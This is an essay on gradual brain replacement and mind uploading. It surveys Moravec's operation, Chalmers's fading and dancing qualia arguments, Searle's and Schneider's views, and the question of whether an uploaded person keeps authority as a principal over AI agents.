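# Gradual neuron replacement: does a slowly uploaded person remain the same person and the same principal?

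## What gradual brain replacement is and the questions it raises

Gradual uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which artificial components take over the work of a living person's brain part by part, until none of the original tissue remains. It is one form of mind uploading, which means moving a person from biological to artificial hardware. Philosophers discuss it because it bears on two old problems, what makes a physical thing conscious and what makes someone the same person from one year to the next. It also raises a newer, more practical problem. Some people now have AI systems that act on their instructions. If such a person went through the procedure, somebody would have to decide whether the AI should keep taking instructions from whoever came out.

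### Moravec's operation

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) described an operation that later writers still retell. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, goes through it step by step. Moravec expected machines to outgrow human intelligence and wanted people to be able to keep up. He thought genetic engineering would still leave people with slow protein brains, and moving the brain into a robot body would not help much because the brain's limits would move with it. The remaining possibility was to get the mind out of the brain without losing the person.

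In Moravec's scenario, the patient stays awake throughout the operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand on the brain's surface. The hand is covered with microscopic instruments and connected by cable to a computer beside the table. The instruments scan the top few millimetres of tissue, mapping its chemistry in three dimensions and detecting the pulses that pass among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements, and a thorough understanding of human neural architecture that Moravec takes for granted, to write a program that models the layer. The program runs on copies of the living tissue's inputs. A screen shows any mismatch between the program's signals and the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two agree almost perfectly.

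Moravec therefore judges success by whether the replacement's output matches the original's. He used the same standard to estimate the computing power needed for the whole brain. He estimated that matching the retina's output to the optic nerve takes about a billion instructions per second, then multiplied by 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions per second for the entire brain.

Before doing anything irreversible, the surgeon gives the patient a pushbutton. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the normal activity of nearby neurons and send the simulation's output to the rest of the brain in place of the scanned layer's signals. The patient presses, releases and presses again, and should feel no difference. The surgeon makes the connection permanent only when the patient is satisfied. The living layer still receives inputs and reacts to them, but its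 output no longer has any effect, and the surgeon cuts the layer away.

The button gives the patient a say at every step, but only over one layer at a time and only over differences that a person can feel. Retellings can easily leave it out. In Strout's *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (1994), the robot works out what the exposed cells are doing, simulates them and removes them without having the patient test the simulation first.

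The hand then sinks a fraction of a millimetre and the cycle starts again. The second simulation exchanges signals with the first and with the remaining tissue. When the skull is finally empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient wakes in a new artificial body. Moravec stipulates that until the skull is empty, the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. He tells the story so that no single step looks like a death. He does not argue in this passage that the patient survives, and leaves the reader to work out where a death might have occurred.

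*After Life* then describes much less conservative changes that people make to themselves after the operation. The new mind can run a thousand times faster, and boredom would be crippling at that speed, so one of the first things its owner will want to do is rewrite the program to delay it. Later, people enlarge their memories, then copy themselves, then merge their memories with other people's, until in the long run they "remember mostly other people's experiences". Moravec thinks the concept of identity will have lost its present meaning by then. These changes need to be kept separate from any that the operation itself causes. Most of the philosophical argument concerns a flawless operation with nothing added.

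### Nanotransfer

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a version called nanotransfer that works on single cells. Tiny robots enter the brain, and each attaches to one neuron. The robot learns how that neuron behaves and which other cells it connects to. Once it can simulate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place. The procedure continues until emulations have replaced all the neurons.

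Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) explains how a silicon chip could work among living cells. Small transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip computes on them, and effectors convert the result into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. Once two adjacent neurons have both been replaced, a digital link can take the place of the converters between them. As the artificial region grows, it handles biochemical signals only at its edge. Glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, might also contribute to the processing, in which case they too would need replacing.

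Nanotransfer has no button. Chalmers supposes that a person who cannot see or hear the procedure need not notice it. The new parts might occupy the places of the old neurons, or they might be processes in a computer that communicates with the brain by radio, which is closer to Moravec's arrangement. The change might take years or hours. All these versions have a long middle period in which artificial parts and living tissue work together as one brain.

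### Instant replacement and scan-and-copy uploading

Two other procedures lack that middle period. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, both advocates of uploading, describe them alongside gradual replacement in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) and argue that either all three preserve personal identity or none does.

Instant replacement begins much as nanotransfer does. Billions of prosthetic neurons spread through the brain, pair with the biological ones and monitor them until they can do the same job. Then a master switch makes all of them take over at once. In scan-and-copy uploading, technicians first preserve the brain by turning it into a glass-like solid or infusing it with plastic. They then slice it, scan the slices and build a working copy from the scans. The original brain has permanently stopped working before the copy starts.

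The end products would normally differ, since replacement leaves an artificial brain in a human head and scanning usually leads to a simulation on a computer. Wiley and Koene remove this difference by assuming that the scan data are used to build an artificial brain atom-for-atom identical to the one replacement would have produced. Any remaining disagreement must then be about the route. Wiley and Koene think the route makes no difference to whether the person survives. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, thinks it does, and that a person could survive the gradual procedure but not the other two procedures. The routes can also differ greatly in speed. In an example Weber takes from Wiley and Koene, gradual replacement at 1,000 neurons per second would last about 1,000 days.

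Independently of these distinctions, uploading may destroy the original brain or leave it running. If the brain keeps running, there are two candidates for being the original person, which causes most of the difficulty in arguments about scanning. People usually picture gradual uploading as destructive, with each piece of tissue removed as its substitute is added, so that a second candidate never appears. Wiley and Koene point out, however, that some variants of gradual replacement spare the original.

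### Where the idea came from

The thought experiment is older than Moravec's book and was first used in a debate about whether computers can understand. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program could never be enough for understanding, because understanding depends on the particular causal powers of the brain. In a published commentary on Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing more and more of your brain cells, each with the same input-output function as the cell it replaced. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as you do now, but at some point you would "stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn meant this as an objection to Searle. He saw little reason to believe that meaning had depended on the brain's material if no one could tell from outside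 when the meaning was gone.

Steven Savitt took up neural replacement in a further reply to Searle in 1982, and Thomas Cuda did so in 1985 in a paper against "neural chauvinism", the prejudice that only neurons can produce a mind. Chalmers credits all three as forerunners, along with a later book by Searle. These works used replacement to argue about what can have a mind. Moravec presented the same sequence of steps as a way for a particular person to go on living, which made the question of who wakes up pressing. The older use continues in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about computer systems with subjective experience, which lists the gradual replacement argument among the reasons for thinking that such systems are possible.

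### Four questions that run together

Someone who asks whether gradual uploading would "work" may be asking about function, experience, identity or authority, and it is easy to mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

**Function** is the question of whether the new brain does what the old one did. The idea of a functional isomorph makes this precise. Chalmers specifies a functional organization by a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules that determine each component's next state from the previous states of all the components and the inputs to the system, and the system's outputs from those previous component states. The rules do not mention what anything is made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share such an organization, described in enough detail to determine how they are disposed to behave, and are in corresponding states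 at the time. A brain made entirely of chips that copy its former neurons would qualify, but a sleeping twin with the same wiring would not, because the twin's neurons are in different states.

A thought experiment can stipulate that function stays the same. In *What Is a Mind?*, Arnold Zuboff imagines replacing a chunk of brain with a gadget that has exactly the same causal relations with the rest of the brain, and concludes from this alone that the person will behave and speak as before. A real operation would have to achieve this sameness of function, which might be impossible. Chalmers concedes that if some part of what neurons do is not computable, no computer can have the same functional organization as a brain.

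**Experience.** Does it still feel like anything to be the patient, and does it feel the same? Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988), which attacks the notion, introduces them as "the ways things seem to us", such as how a glass of milk looks to you at sunset.

Searle later described a patient whose field of consciousness shrinks as silicon replaces the brain, even though every test of behaviour comes out normal. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees, the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers does not believe this could happen to a true functional isomorph, but he needs a further argument to rule it out, because a functional isomorph is defined by its causal relations, without reference to experience.

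The question of **identity** is whether the person who wakes up is the one who went in. "The same" can mean qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, as two coins fresh from one die are. It can also mean numerically identical, or one and the same thing, as the coin in your hand is the coin you picked up this morning, even if you have scratched it since. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a molecule-for-molecule twin. The twin is a functional isomorph of the original, so on Chalmers's view it has the same kind of conscious states. If someone kills the original and spares the twin, the original still dies. Having the same kind of experience therefore doesn't guarantee being the same person. The philosopher Huaping Wang (2026) makes a similar argument against uploading in general: if an upload did turn out to be conscious, the consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me".

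The twin case doesn't settle whether a gradually uploaded patient remains the same person, because the patient, unlike a twin, would have developed from the original by small steps. Many philosophers think a person persists through time by psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character in which each state helps to cause later ones. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being ten is still linked to her ten-year-old self if she remembers being forty and, at forty, remembered being ten. Gradual uploading might preserve such a chain, which the twin lacks.

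**Authority.** Does the person keep their authority over those who act for them? A principal is the person on whose behalf, and under whose authority, an agent acts. If an AI pays Ana's bills and books her travel on her instructions, Ana is its principal. Her standing is her entitlement to have the AI follow those instructions. A thief who picks up her unlocked phone may get the AI to obey but has no standing.

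A person's standing does not depend on identity alone. Identity can matter, as when a scan leaves the original Dave alive and Chalmers finds it natural to say that the biological Dave keeps the rights to Dave's possessions because he is Dave. But a person can also lose authority while remaining the same person. If Ana develops severe dementia, a court may appoint a guardian to manage her money, and we can still say she is Ana. Authority can also pass to someone else, as when Ana dies and her executor takes over the accounts.

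## Chalmers's argument that consciousness would survive

Chalmers thinks that if a patient's new brain does exactly what the old one did, the patient's experience stays exactly the same. His argument does not depend on any theory of why brains produce experience. He supposes that experience is lost during the replacement, considers what people partway through would be like, and finds them too strange to be plausible.

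### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers calls his conclusion the principle of organizational invariance: every functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a system with a silicon chip for every neuron, and the same pattern of interaction among the chips, would have the same experiences as the brain. On this view, the brain's material matters only through its effect on how the parts interact.

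Only some properties depend on organization in this way. A simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of how the parts work together, but a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers puts consciousness in the same class as being a computer. People who cite the rainstorm to dismiss uploading are assuming that consciousness is like wetness, which is the point in dispute.

The principle would be absurd if isomorphs had to match only coarsely. At a very coarse level, a brain is just two hemispheres that affect each other, and many unconscious things also have two parts that do this. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably detailed enough, and that a coarser one might be.

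The principle concerns what is possible given the actual laws of nature, which philosophers call natural or nomological possibility. Chalmers accepts that we can describe a silicon duplicate of a person with no inner life without contradicting ourselves, just as we can describe a world in which relativity is false. Nobody counts that second description as evidence against Einstein, and Chalmers likewise denies that the laws of nature allow such a duplicate.

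This restriction explains how Chalmers can be a mild dualist and still think that silicon could be conscious. He thinks experience is a fundamental feature of the world that no amount of physical information would let us deduce. But if laws of nature connect experience to physical systems, we still have to find out which physical properties those laws involve, and organization is as good a candidate as chemistry. Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, but that experience may still be something beyond organization.

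Opponents of the principle usually describe a system with the right organization and appeal to the intuition that it has no experience. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China playing the parts of a brain's neurons, and Searle imagined water pipes doing so. Others argue that an isomorph might have experience of a different kind, seeing blue where the original sees red. Chalmers replies to Block that it is just as hard to see why a mass of a hundred billion neurons should be conscious, and yet it is. Since neither side's intuition settles much, Chalmers uses gradual replacement to ask about the intermediate systems, which are still largely human brains.

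Chalmers does not offer a proof, and says that an opponent can still maintain that isomorphs are unconscious, but that this has consequences that are harder to accept than the opponent probably expected.

### Robot and Joe

The fading qualia argument begins by assuming that the principle is false. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a conscious person could have a functional isomorph with no experience at all. Call it Robot, and suppose that it has no experience because its parts are silicon chips and not neurons.
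2. There could then be a series of systems leading from the person to Robot, each differing from the one before by one more neuron exchanged for a chip that does the same local job.
3. Every system in the series has the same functional organization, so every one of them speaks, reasons and behaves as the person does.
4. The person has rich experience and Robot has none. Somewhere in the series, then, either rich experience vanishes at a single step or it fades through intermediate degrees.
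5. For experience to vanish at a single step, there would have to be a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature.
6. For experience to fade, there would have to be a conscious and fully rational being who is wrong about almost everything it experiences.
7. Both are very implausible. It is therefore very implausible that Robot lacks experience.

Chalmers illustrates fading with Joe, a character about halfway along the series. The original person is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe is in the same situation, but by hypothesis his experience has dimmed. Perhaps the red looks tepid pink to him, several shades that the original could tell apart look alike, the crowd sounds like a distant rumble and the headache is only a very mild twinge.

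Joe reports none of this. He exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because he is disposed to say whatever the original would say. If belief depends on how one's cognitive system works, he sincerely believes that the colours are vivid and that his head is pounding. His eyes and brain still separate wavelengths of light, and he judges that he sees the different shades, but his experience does not contain those shades.

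Chalmers objects to the idea that experience could fade while function stays the same. In ordinary life, when experience is reduced, function differs too. Someone falling asleep functions differently and does not insist that everything is as vivid as ever. A dog sees fewer colours than we do and is correspondingly worse at telling them apart. He says that wherever we can check, conscious beings who are rational and paying attention can form reasonable judgments about their own experience. Joe would be an enormous exception, with nothing wrong in his thinking to explain it.

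Robot also says, wrongly, that the uniforms are bright, but its error is less troubling than Joe's. If Robot has no experience, there is nobody there to be out of touch with it. Joe is conscious, so the argument concentrates on cases like his in the middle of the series.

Critics most often attack the premise about self-knowledge. In Searle's rival description of Joe's case, the patient knows that everything has gone dark but cannot say so. People who are blind and sincerely deny it also seem to be real cases of massive error about one's own experience. Chalmers answers that Joe has no spare processing to form the secret beliefs Searle describes, and that people who deny their blindness have impaired reasoning, while Joe does not.

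If the argument works, it applies to much more than silicon, including a case where tiny people replace the neurons one by one, each doing a single cell's job. Chalmers accepts that the population of China, suitably organized, would therefore be conscious. He also considers a case where the tiny people take over each other's tasks until one of them does all the work by reading and updating marks on paper. He holds that the system as a whole would still have the original person's experience, though the worker inside would not. Some readers will find this harder to believe than a case like Joe's, and they can conclude instead that a rational person can be badly wrong about their own experience.

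### Suddenly disappearing qualia

Chalmers finds it least plausible that consciousness would suddenly disappear at some point during the replacement, though this is the first possibility many people think of. If replacing one neuron with a chip could end all of a person's vivid experience, one particular neuron would have to be decisive, and any position for it in the series, whether at 50 or 75 percent replaced, seems arbitrary. That neuron could also be replaced a few molecules at a time, and one of those small replacements would then have to make the difference between experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing.

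Chalmers later turned the last point into a regress. If replacing one component supposedly ends experience, that component can instead be replaced in ten or more smaller parts. Experience then either fades over those replacements, which raises Joe's problem again, or vanishes with one of them. In that case, the part responsible can be divided again. Repeating this eventually leads to either fading or a total loss of experience caused by replacing some minute element.

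Small causes can have large effects, as when a slight change in conditions tips a system into a very different state. Chalmers replied in 1995 that even in these systems the large effect depends continuously on the small cause, so there would still be intermediate cases in which consciousness fades. In the fundamental laws known so far, he said, one magnitude never jumps in response to an arbitrarily small change in another.

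The philosophers Sebastián and Martínez (2024) have tried to make a sudden loss respectable with a model of this tipping kind. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes it. Let H measure how vivid a person's experience is, and let L correspond to the number of active neurons in the brain. Suppose that H changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

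H can settle only at values that make the right-hand side zero. While L is above −1/4, one of these is a stable value above about 0.7. When L drops below −1/4, the only one left is zero. (L's scale evidently includes negative values.) Replacing one more neuron could then take a person from vivid experience to a state in which experience must die away completely.

Mogensen also wants to resist Chalmers, but he is not persuaded. Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Even in their model, H falls continuously to zero rather than jumping there. During that fall, the patient would be in Joe's position, with dim experience and undiminished reports, so the model seems to face the problem it was meant to avoid.

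One of Chalmers's points against sudden loss is weaker than it looks. He thought it bizarre that switching back and forth between a neuron and its chip could make a field of experience blink in and out of existence. Mogensen points out that ordinary consciousness may already consist of separate frames with gaps between them, and there is some evidence for this. We would not notice the gaps because we would not be conscious during them.

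The strength of the objection from discontinuity also depends on one's view of experience. If experience is fundamental, as Chalmers thinks, then its sudden loss requires a jump in a fundamental law. Someone who thinks experience is just a kind of brain activity needs no such law and can say, as Mogensen does, that it becomes vague whether the half-silicon system still has brain activity at all.

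### Why this is not a heap argument

An argument that moves from one extreme to the other by tiny steps is suspect. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so by repeating the step we can "prove" that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. The parallel argument about brains would be that replacing one neuron with a chip cannot make a conscious person unconscious, so replacing a second cannot either, and so on until the brain is all silicon.

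Chalmers's argument differs from the heap argument, which goes wrong by treating being a heap as all or nothing when there is a range of doubtful cases. Chalmers allows for a range from the start, since fading is one of his two options. As Mogensen notes, he even seems to allow that one more chip might take a system from very faint experience to none, which the heap-style argument has to deny. He rejects the cases in the middle because they would include people like Joe. Without the claim about self-knowledge, the small steps would not establish his conclusion.

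### The dancing qualia argument

The fading argument establishes at most that an isomorph has some experience, and leaves open whether it is the same kind of experience. Suppose the silicon version of you sees blue where you see red. The systems in between might see various purples. Someone who sees purple and calls it "red" is not wrong in the way Joe is, because they really experience every difference in shade they report. Chalmers needs another argument to rule this out, and it again starts by assuming what he wants to refute.

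The series that leads from a person who sees red to an isomorph who sees blue can be divided into ten steps, each replacing another 10 percent of the brain with silicon. Red and blue are too different for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so at least one pair of neighbouring systems must have experiences different enough that a single person who had one after the other would notice the change. Yet those two systems differ in no more than a tenth of their parts.

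Chalmers casts himself as one of the pair and calls the other Bill. In this simplified example, Chalmers sees red and Bill sees blue. They are physically identical except that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a small region of neurons.

Now surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup. Both circuits always receive the same inputs, so their states stay matched, but a switch determines which one sends its output to the rest of the brain. While the neurons are in control, the backup has no effect, and Chalmers goes on seeing red. When someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over. Chalmers is now physically just like Bill, apart from some idle neurons that affect nothing, so he should see what Bill sees. The apple on his desk now looks blue instead of red. If someone flips the switch several times, the colours "dance" before his eyes.

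He cannot notice the change. To notice it he would have to form a new thought, such as "something strange just happened", and a new thought requires a difference in how his brain is working. There is no such difference, because the rest of the brain receives exactly the signals it would have received if nobody had touched the switch. He does not flinch, exclaim or lose his train of thought, even if he is staring at the apple and waiting for something to happen.

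Chalmers takes this to be absurd. If experience changes that much in front of a rational person who is paying full attention, the person ought to be able to notice. He adds that giving up this principle would raise doubts about our own experience. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons keep working the same way. Evolution selects for that stable function, but not for any other molecular details that might affect how red looks. If experience depended on such details, the colours we see might be changing now without our noticing.

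Somebody could in principle carry out this experiment, but Chalmers sees no point in it because we already know that the subject will report an unchanging red. He thinks this report would be hard to dispute seriously, even though it would not be a proof. That seems to give the report too much weight, because the set-up guarantees that the subject would say the same thing if the colours were dancing. The pushbutton in Moravec's operation is nearly the same device and has the same limitation. A patient who presses and releases it and feels no difference has good evidence that the simulation matches the tissue's function. This is evidence about experience only if the patient would have noticed a change in experience, which is the premise Chalmers needs.

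### Loopholes, and a change of ranking

The figure of one-tenth is a compromise. If the switch controlled half the brain, flipping it might arguably create a new person, and it would not be odd for a new person to notice no change. Smaller regions avoid that problem. But a larger region means fewer steps between the two ends, so the argument can cover smaller differences in experience.

For this reason, Chalmers concedes that his argument might not rule out very mild differences in experience. If there are nine shades between dark red and a slightly darker red, for example, each indistinguishable from the next, nobody should expect a subject to notice the switch. He thinks this gap in the argument can be narrowed, because colour experience probably depends mainly on a small part of the visual cortex that could be switched all at once. Any difference that remained would be too slight to worry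 a patient much.

The argument has other gaps. It does not directly rule out the possibility that a change of speed alters experience, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain cannot simply take over from living tissue, though one could still run the experiment on a slowed-down version of the fast system. The switch also cannot vary a system's past, so present experience might depend on past events that left no trace in the system's physical state. And colours at the edge of vision might change while the person is not attending to them. Chalmers considers all of these possibilities coherent but poorly motivated. Speed is the most relevant to uploading, because Moravec expected people to run their new minds a thousand times faster.

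The dancing argument also applies to absent qualia. If Robot is unconscious, the series of systems leading to it must include two that are similar but whose experience differs markedly. Switching between them would make experience alternate between vivid and dull without the subject noticing. Chalmers at first thought this the stronger argument even on the question of whether isomorphs are conscious at all. He wrote in 1995 that an opponent might tolerate the case of Joe, but that dancing qualia were an order of magnitude harder to accept because the change is so sudden and striking. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers had come to regard the fading argument as the stronger one. This matters most for the claim that the new experience would be the same in kind, since only the dancing argument supports that claim.

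### Impossible chips and uncomputable neurons

One objection is that the chips may be impossible to build. Chalmers distinguishes several versions of this objection. One is that the operation is beyond our technology, but that has no bearing on what the laws of nature allow. We already have prosthetic limbs, and he sees no reason in principle why there could not be a prosthetic neuron.

A technical obstacle might prevent gradual replacement in humans, such as too little room in the skull for a working chip. Chalmers answers that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some other pairs of systems. An objector would then have to say that organization determines experience in those systems but not in ours, which looks arbitrary.

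A deeper worry is that what neurons do may not be computable. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, but says that if it is true, silicon systems are irrelevant to the principle because none of them is an isomorph of a brain. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he also leaves open whether a silicon isomorph is possible and claims only that if there is one, it has the same sort of experience as the original.

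This reply defends the principle but is much less useful to the patient. As Mogensen points out, a conditional claim of this kind is consistent with the only possible isomorphs of a brain being made of neurons, glia and the like. Somebody deciding whether to have the operation wants to know that the available chips will work as replacements for neurons, and the argument cannot show that.

### Imperfect copies and the same person

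The principle applies only to exact isomorphs. Searle also imagined that the implants might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers rightly sets that case aside, because a paralysed patient no longer has the original organization and so cannot be a counterexample. But the same rule excludes patients that an optimist would like to include. If each chip matches its neuron almost all the time but occasionally fires a little late, the resulting brain is not an isomorph of the old one. Its experience may well be almost the same, but that needs a separate argument. Step 3 of the fading argument fails for this patient. So does the reason for thinking that nobody could notice a switch, because it depended on the two circuits sending identical signals.

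The argument also does not show that the person who wakes up is the person who went in. Chalmers says explicitly that organization does not settle numerical identity, and he argues separately that a person could survive gradual uploading. Neither of his two arguments about qualia could settle the question. The fading argument uses a series of possible systems from the person to Robot, and it works whether or not those systems are stages in one life. The dancing argument cannot prove that the same person is there throughout, because it assumes that one subject is present before and after the flip. Chalmers keeps the switched region small for this reason.

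For the same reason, organizational invariance gives gradual replacement no advantage in preserving experience. If the principle is true, any exact isomorph has the original's kind of experience, including one that technicians build from a scan after the brain has stopped. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue for the principle, but the principle itself concerns only what a system is like at a given time.

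Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave as they always did, few will seriously doubt that these people are conscious. He compares such doubt to supposing that people of another ethnicity are zombies. He is probably right about what people will come to believe. But partly uploaded friends would be equally convincing if they were in Joe's predicament, so widespread confidence would not be further evidence that experience survives.

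### Geoffrey Hinton and present-day AI

A simpler version of the argument has entered public debate about whether AI systems are already conscious. In early 2025 the broadcaster Andrew Marr asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on LBC, a British radio station, whether consciousness had perhaps already arrived inside AI. Hinton answered "yes, I do," according to Mindplex's *AI could be already conscious, says Geoffrey Hinton* (2025). Kit Heren reported the claim for LBC in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*, without mentioning neurons. According to Fanatical Futurist's *The Godfather of AI says the technology is already concious* (2025), Hinton supported the claim by imagining one neuron in your brain replaced by a silicon circuit that behaves the same way. You would surely still be conscious, and the same would hold after a second replacement and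 a third, until you were a conscious person with a circuit board for a brain. On this argument, there is then no reason to doubt that existing AIs are conscious. This is a paraphrase, so Hinton may have put the steps more carefully.

In this form it is a heap argument, and Fanatical Futurist has a good reply. You would remain conscious if a microscopic rubber duck replaced one of your neurons, or a second, or a third, but at some point you would stop being conscious. The same might be true of silicon. This reply does not affect Chalmers's own argument, because a rubber duck does not do a neuron's job. A person whose neurons were gradually replaced with ducks would soon start to behave differently and then stop behaving at all. Chalmers's argument depends on replacements that keep everything working, and on the claim that a rational person could not be as wrong as Joe.

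Neither form of Chalmers's argument supports the last step, from a silicon brain to existing AIs. He starts with a human being, whom we know to be conscious, and argues that systems with the same fine-grained organization are conscious too. A chatbot does not have the organization of a human brain, and nobody has made one by replacing a person's neurons. It might be conscious for some other reason, but the argument does not cover which other kinds of organization produce experience.

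Hinton may not need the neuron replacement argument, because he means something less demanding by experience. As Martin Cid Magazine describes his view, to have a subjective experience is to register a state of the world that turns out not to match reality. His example is a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that reaches for the wrong place because someone has put a prism in front of the lens. Once told about the prism, the chatbot might say that its visual experience had put the object in the wrong place, and Hinton thinks it would be using the word "experience" as a person does. If that is all experience is, a system's functioning settles whether it has any. But Chalmers asks whether red still looks red to Joe, and the prism test can't answer that because Joe would pass it either way.

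## Whether a partly replaced person could be wrong about their own experience

Chalmers's argument depends on his claim that a rational person could not be badly wrong about their own experience. If experience faded during replacement, a patient like Joe would sincerely report vivid colours while seeing faint ones, which Chalmers thinks is too large a mistake for a rational person to make. Searle thinks the patient could know the truth but be unable to say it. Most later critics accept that the patient would be wrong, but argue that we should expect the mistake.

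### Searle's three outcomes

Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, imagines doctors putting silicon chips into a failing brain and describes three possible outcomes. In the first, the chips have the same causal powers as the tissue they replace, so they cause the same mental life and behaviour. In the second, the chips copy only the tissue's inputs and outputs, and the patient behaves as before while consciousness shrinks to nothing. As this happens, the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice report seeing a red object. In the third, the mental life continues but the patient can no longer express it. Searle notes that this can happen without silicon, since patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can be completely paralysed but fully conscious.

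Searle concludes that the brain's capacity to cause conscious experience is separate from its capacity to cause behaviour, so a system could have either without the other. He still counts behaviour as evidence of consciousness, but only together with some knowledge of what causes the behaviour. He is sure that his dog is conscious because it behaves suitably and has eyes, ears and skin that work much as his own do. By this standard, a patient's reports should count for less as chips replace more of the brain, because the causes of those reports become less like the causes of ours.

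Imagining the three outcomes does not show that the laws of nature allow them all. Chalmers agrees that the second is conceivable but denies that it could happen to a functional isomorph. He separately objects to the idea that the patient would know about it.

### Whether there is room for the belief "I can't see"

The objection is that the patient has nothing to think the secret thought with. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would in someone enjoying a basketball game, where they support thoughts about the game. No other neural activity is left to support the belief "I can't see anything", the wish to cry out or the amazement. The chips might hold these extra thoughts, but Searle surely does not want to say that silicon thinks. The change in belief would also be huge, which Chalmers compares to going from enjoying the game to believing that one is trapped in a horror film. If so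 large a change left no trace in the brain's processing, the same organization would have to support one set of beliefs in neurons and a completely different set in silicon, for no apparent reason.

This reply assumes that what people believe depends on how their brains function. Searle can reject that assumption, because he holds that functional role is irrelevant to whether a conscious mental state exists. He can also point out that the new belief could depend on a physical difference, since part of the brain is now silicon. But he would then have to explain why chips that only fail to produce vision should also produce a new horror that fits the patient's situation, without changing how any neuron fires. It is hard to see why a missing contribution would add something to the patient's mental life rather than only take something away.

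Chalmers's reply does not rule out a weaker version of Searle's idea. Ned Block's *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) suggests that the concepts we use to think about our own experience include a kind of sample of it. If so, when Joe thinks "I am having this experience", a change in the experience might change what he is thinking, even though his neurons fire as before. But the changed thought could not have any effects, such as alarming Joe or making him hesitate, because those would require a difference in processing.

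Chalmers has a good answer to the horrified patient, but it still leaves a patient who is content and wrong about their own experience. This is only partly reassuring for someone considering the operation. They would not be trapped inside a body that kept giving the wrong answers, but they would not report a problem either. The answer also covers only exact isomorphs. A faulty chip in the speech areas could presumably leave a real patient with thoughts they could not voice. Their brain activity would then differ from normal, and doctors might be able to detect the difference.

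### Schneider's chip test

If people would notice a loss of experience, one could test a chip by asking its users whether they had lost any. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) describes such a test in a reply on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. In her scenario, set in 2045, a company called I,Brain offers to replace parts of ageing brains with microchips while the customers stay awake. When surgeons replace a part that supports some aspect of consciousness, a customer who loses something, such as part of the visual field, will probably notice and say so.

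One bad result would show little, because the chip might be badly made. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, a recorded talk, Schneider supposes that designers try for ten years, with carbon nanotubes as well as silicon, and that every chip leaves the patient with a deficit. She would take this as strong evidence that machines built from those materials are not conscious. If the chips worked, she would conclude that a machine made from them could be conscious, but it would still need testing, because it might be organized wrongly even if the material was suitable.

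The test proceeds in small steps because Schneider does not trust the word of a person whose brain is already all silicon. Such a person might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. She does trust a person's judgment after one small part is replaced, because she thinks neither intelligence nor consciousness is likely to vanish at such a step. If nobody reports a loss at any stage, the replacement can continue until no biological brain remains.

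Schneider also thinks real chips probably wouldn't be functional isomorphs. They might be faster than the tissue, or they might only roughly copy the function of a minicolumn (a small group of cells in the brain's outer layer). The signals from a rough copy might differ enough for a patient to notice a gap. This makes her test more informative than Chalmers's switch, which can only produce a report of no change.

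Even so, a reported gap is hard to interpret. The patient can report it only if the chip sends the rest of the brain different signals from those the tissue sent, so the chip doesn't do everything the tissue did. We would then not know whether the chip's material or its design caused the gap. The result would be more suggestive if it resembled blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess correctly what is there. If the patient could still guess correctly but no longer reported seeing, the chip would at least be processing visual information. But its function would still differ from that of the tissue, which had supported the reports too.

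A reader of the blog raised another limitation, and Schwitzgebel agreed. A patient who loses some visual experience learns that the chip does not contribute to their own consciousness, but the chip might still support a separate consciousness that the patient cannot access.

### Why a good result would not reassure a sceptic

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object mainly to what Schneider would infer from a successful replacement. They say her test has an audience problem. People who already believe a silicon-brained person's claim to be conscious do not need the test, while those who do not believe it need a reason to accept the same claim from someone whose brain is mostly silicon, and Schneider does not give them one.

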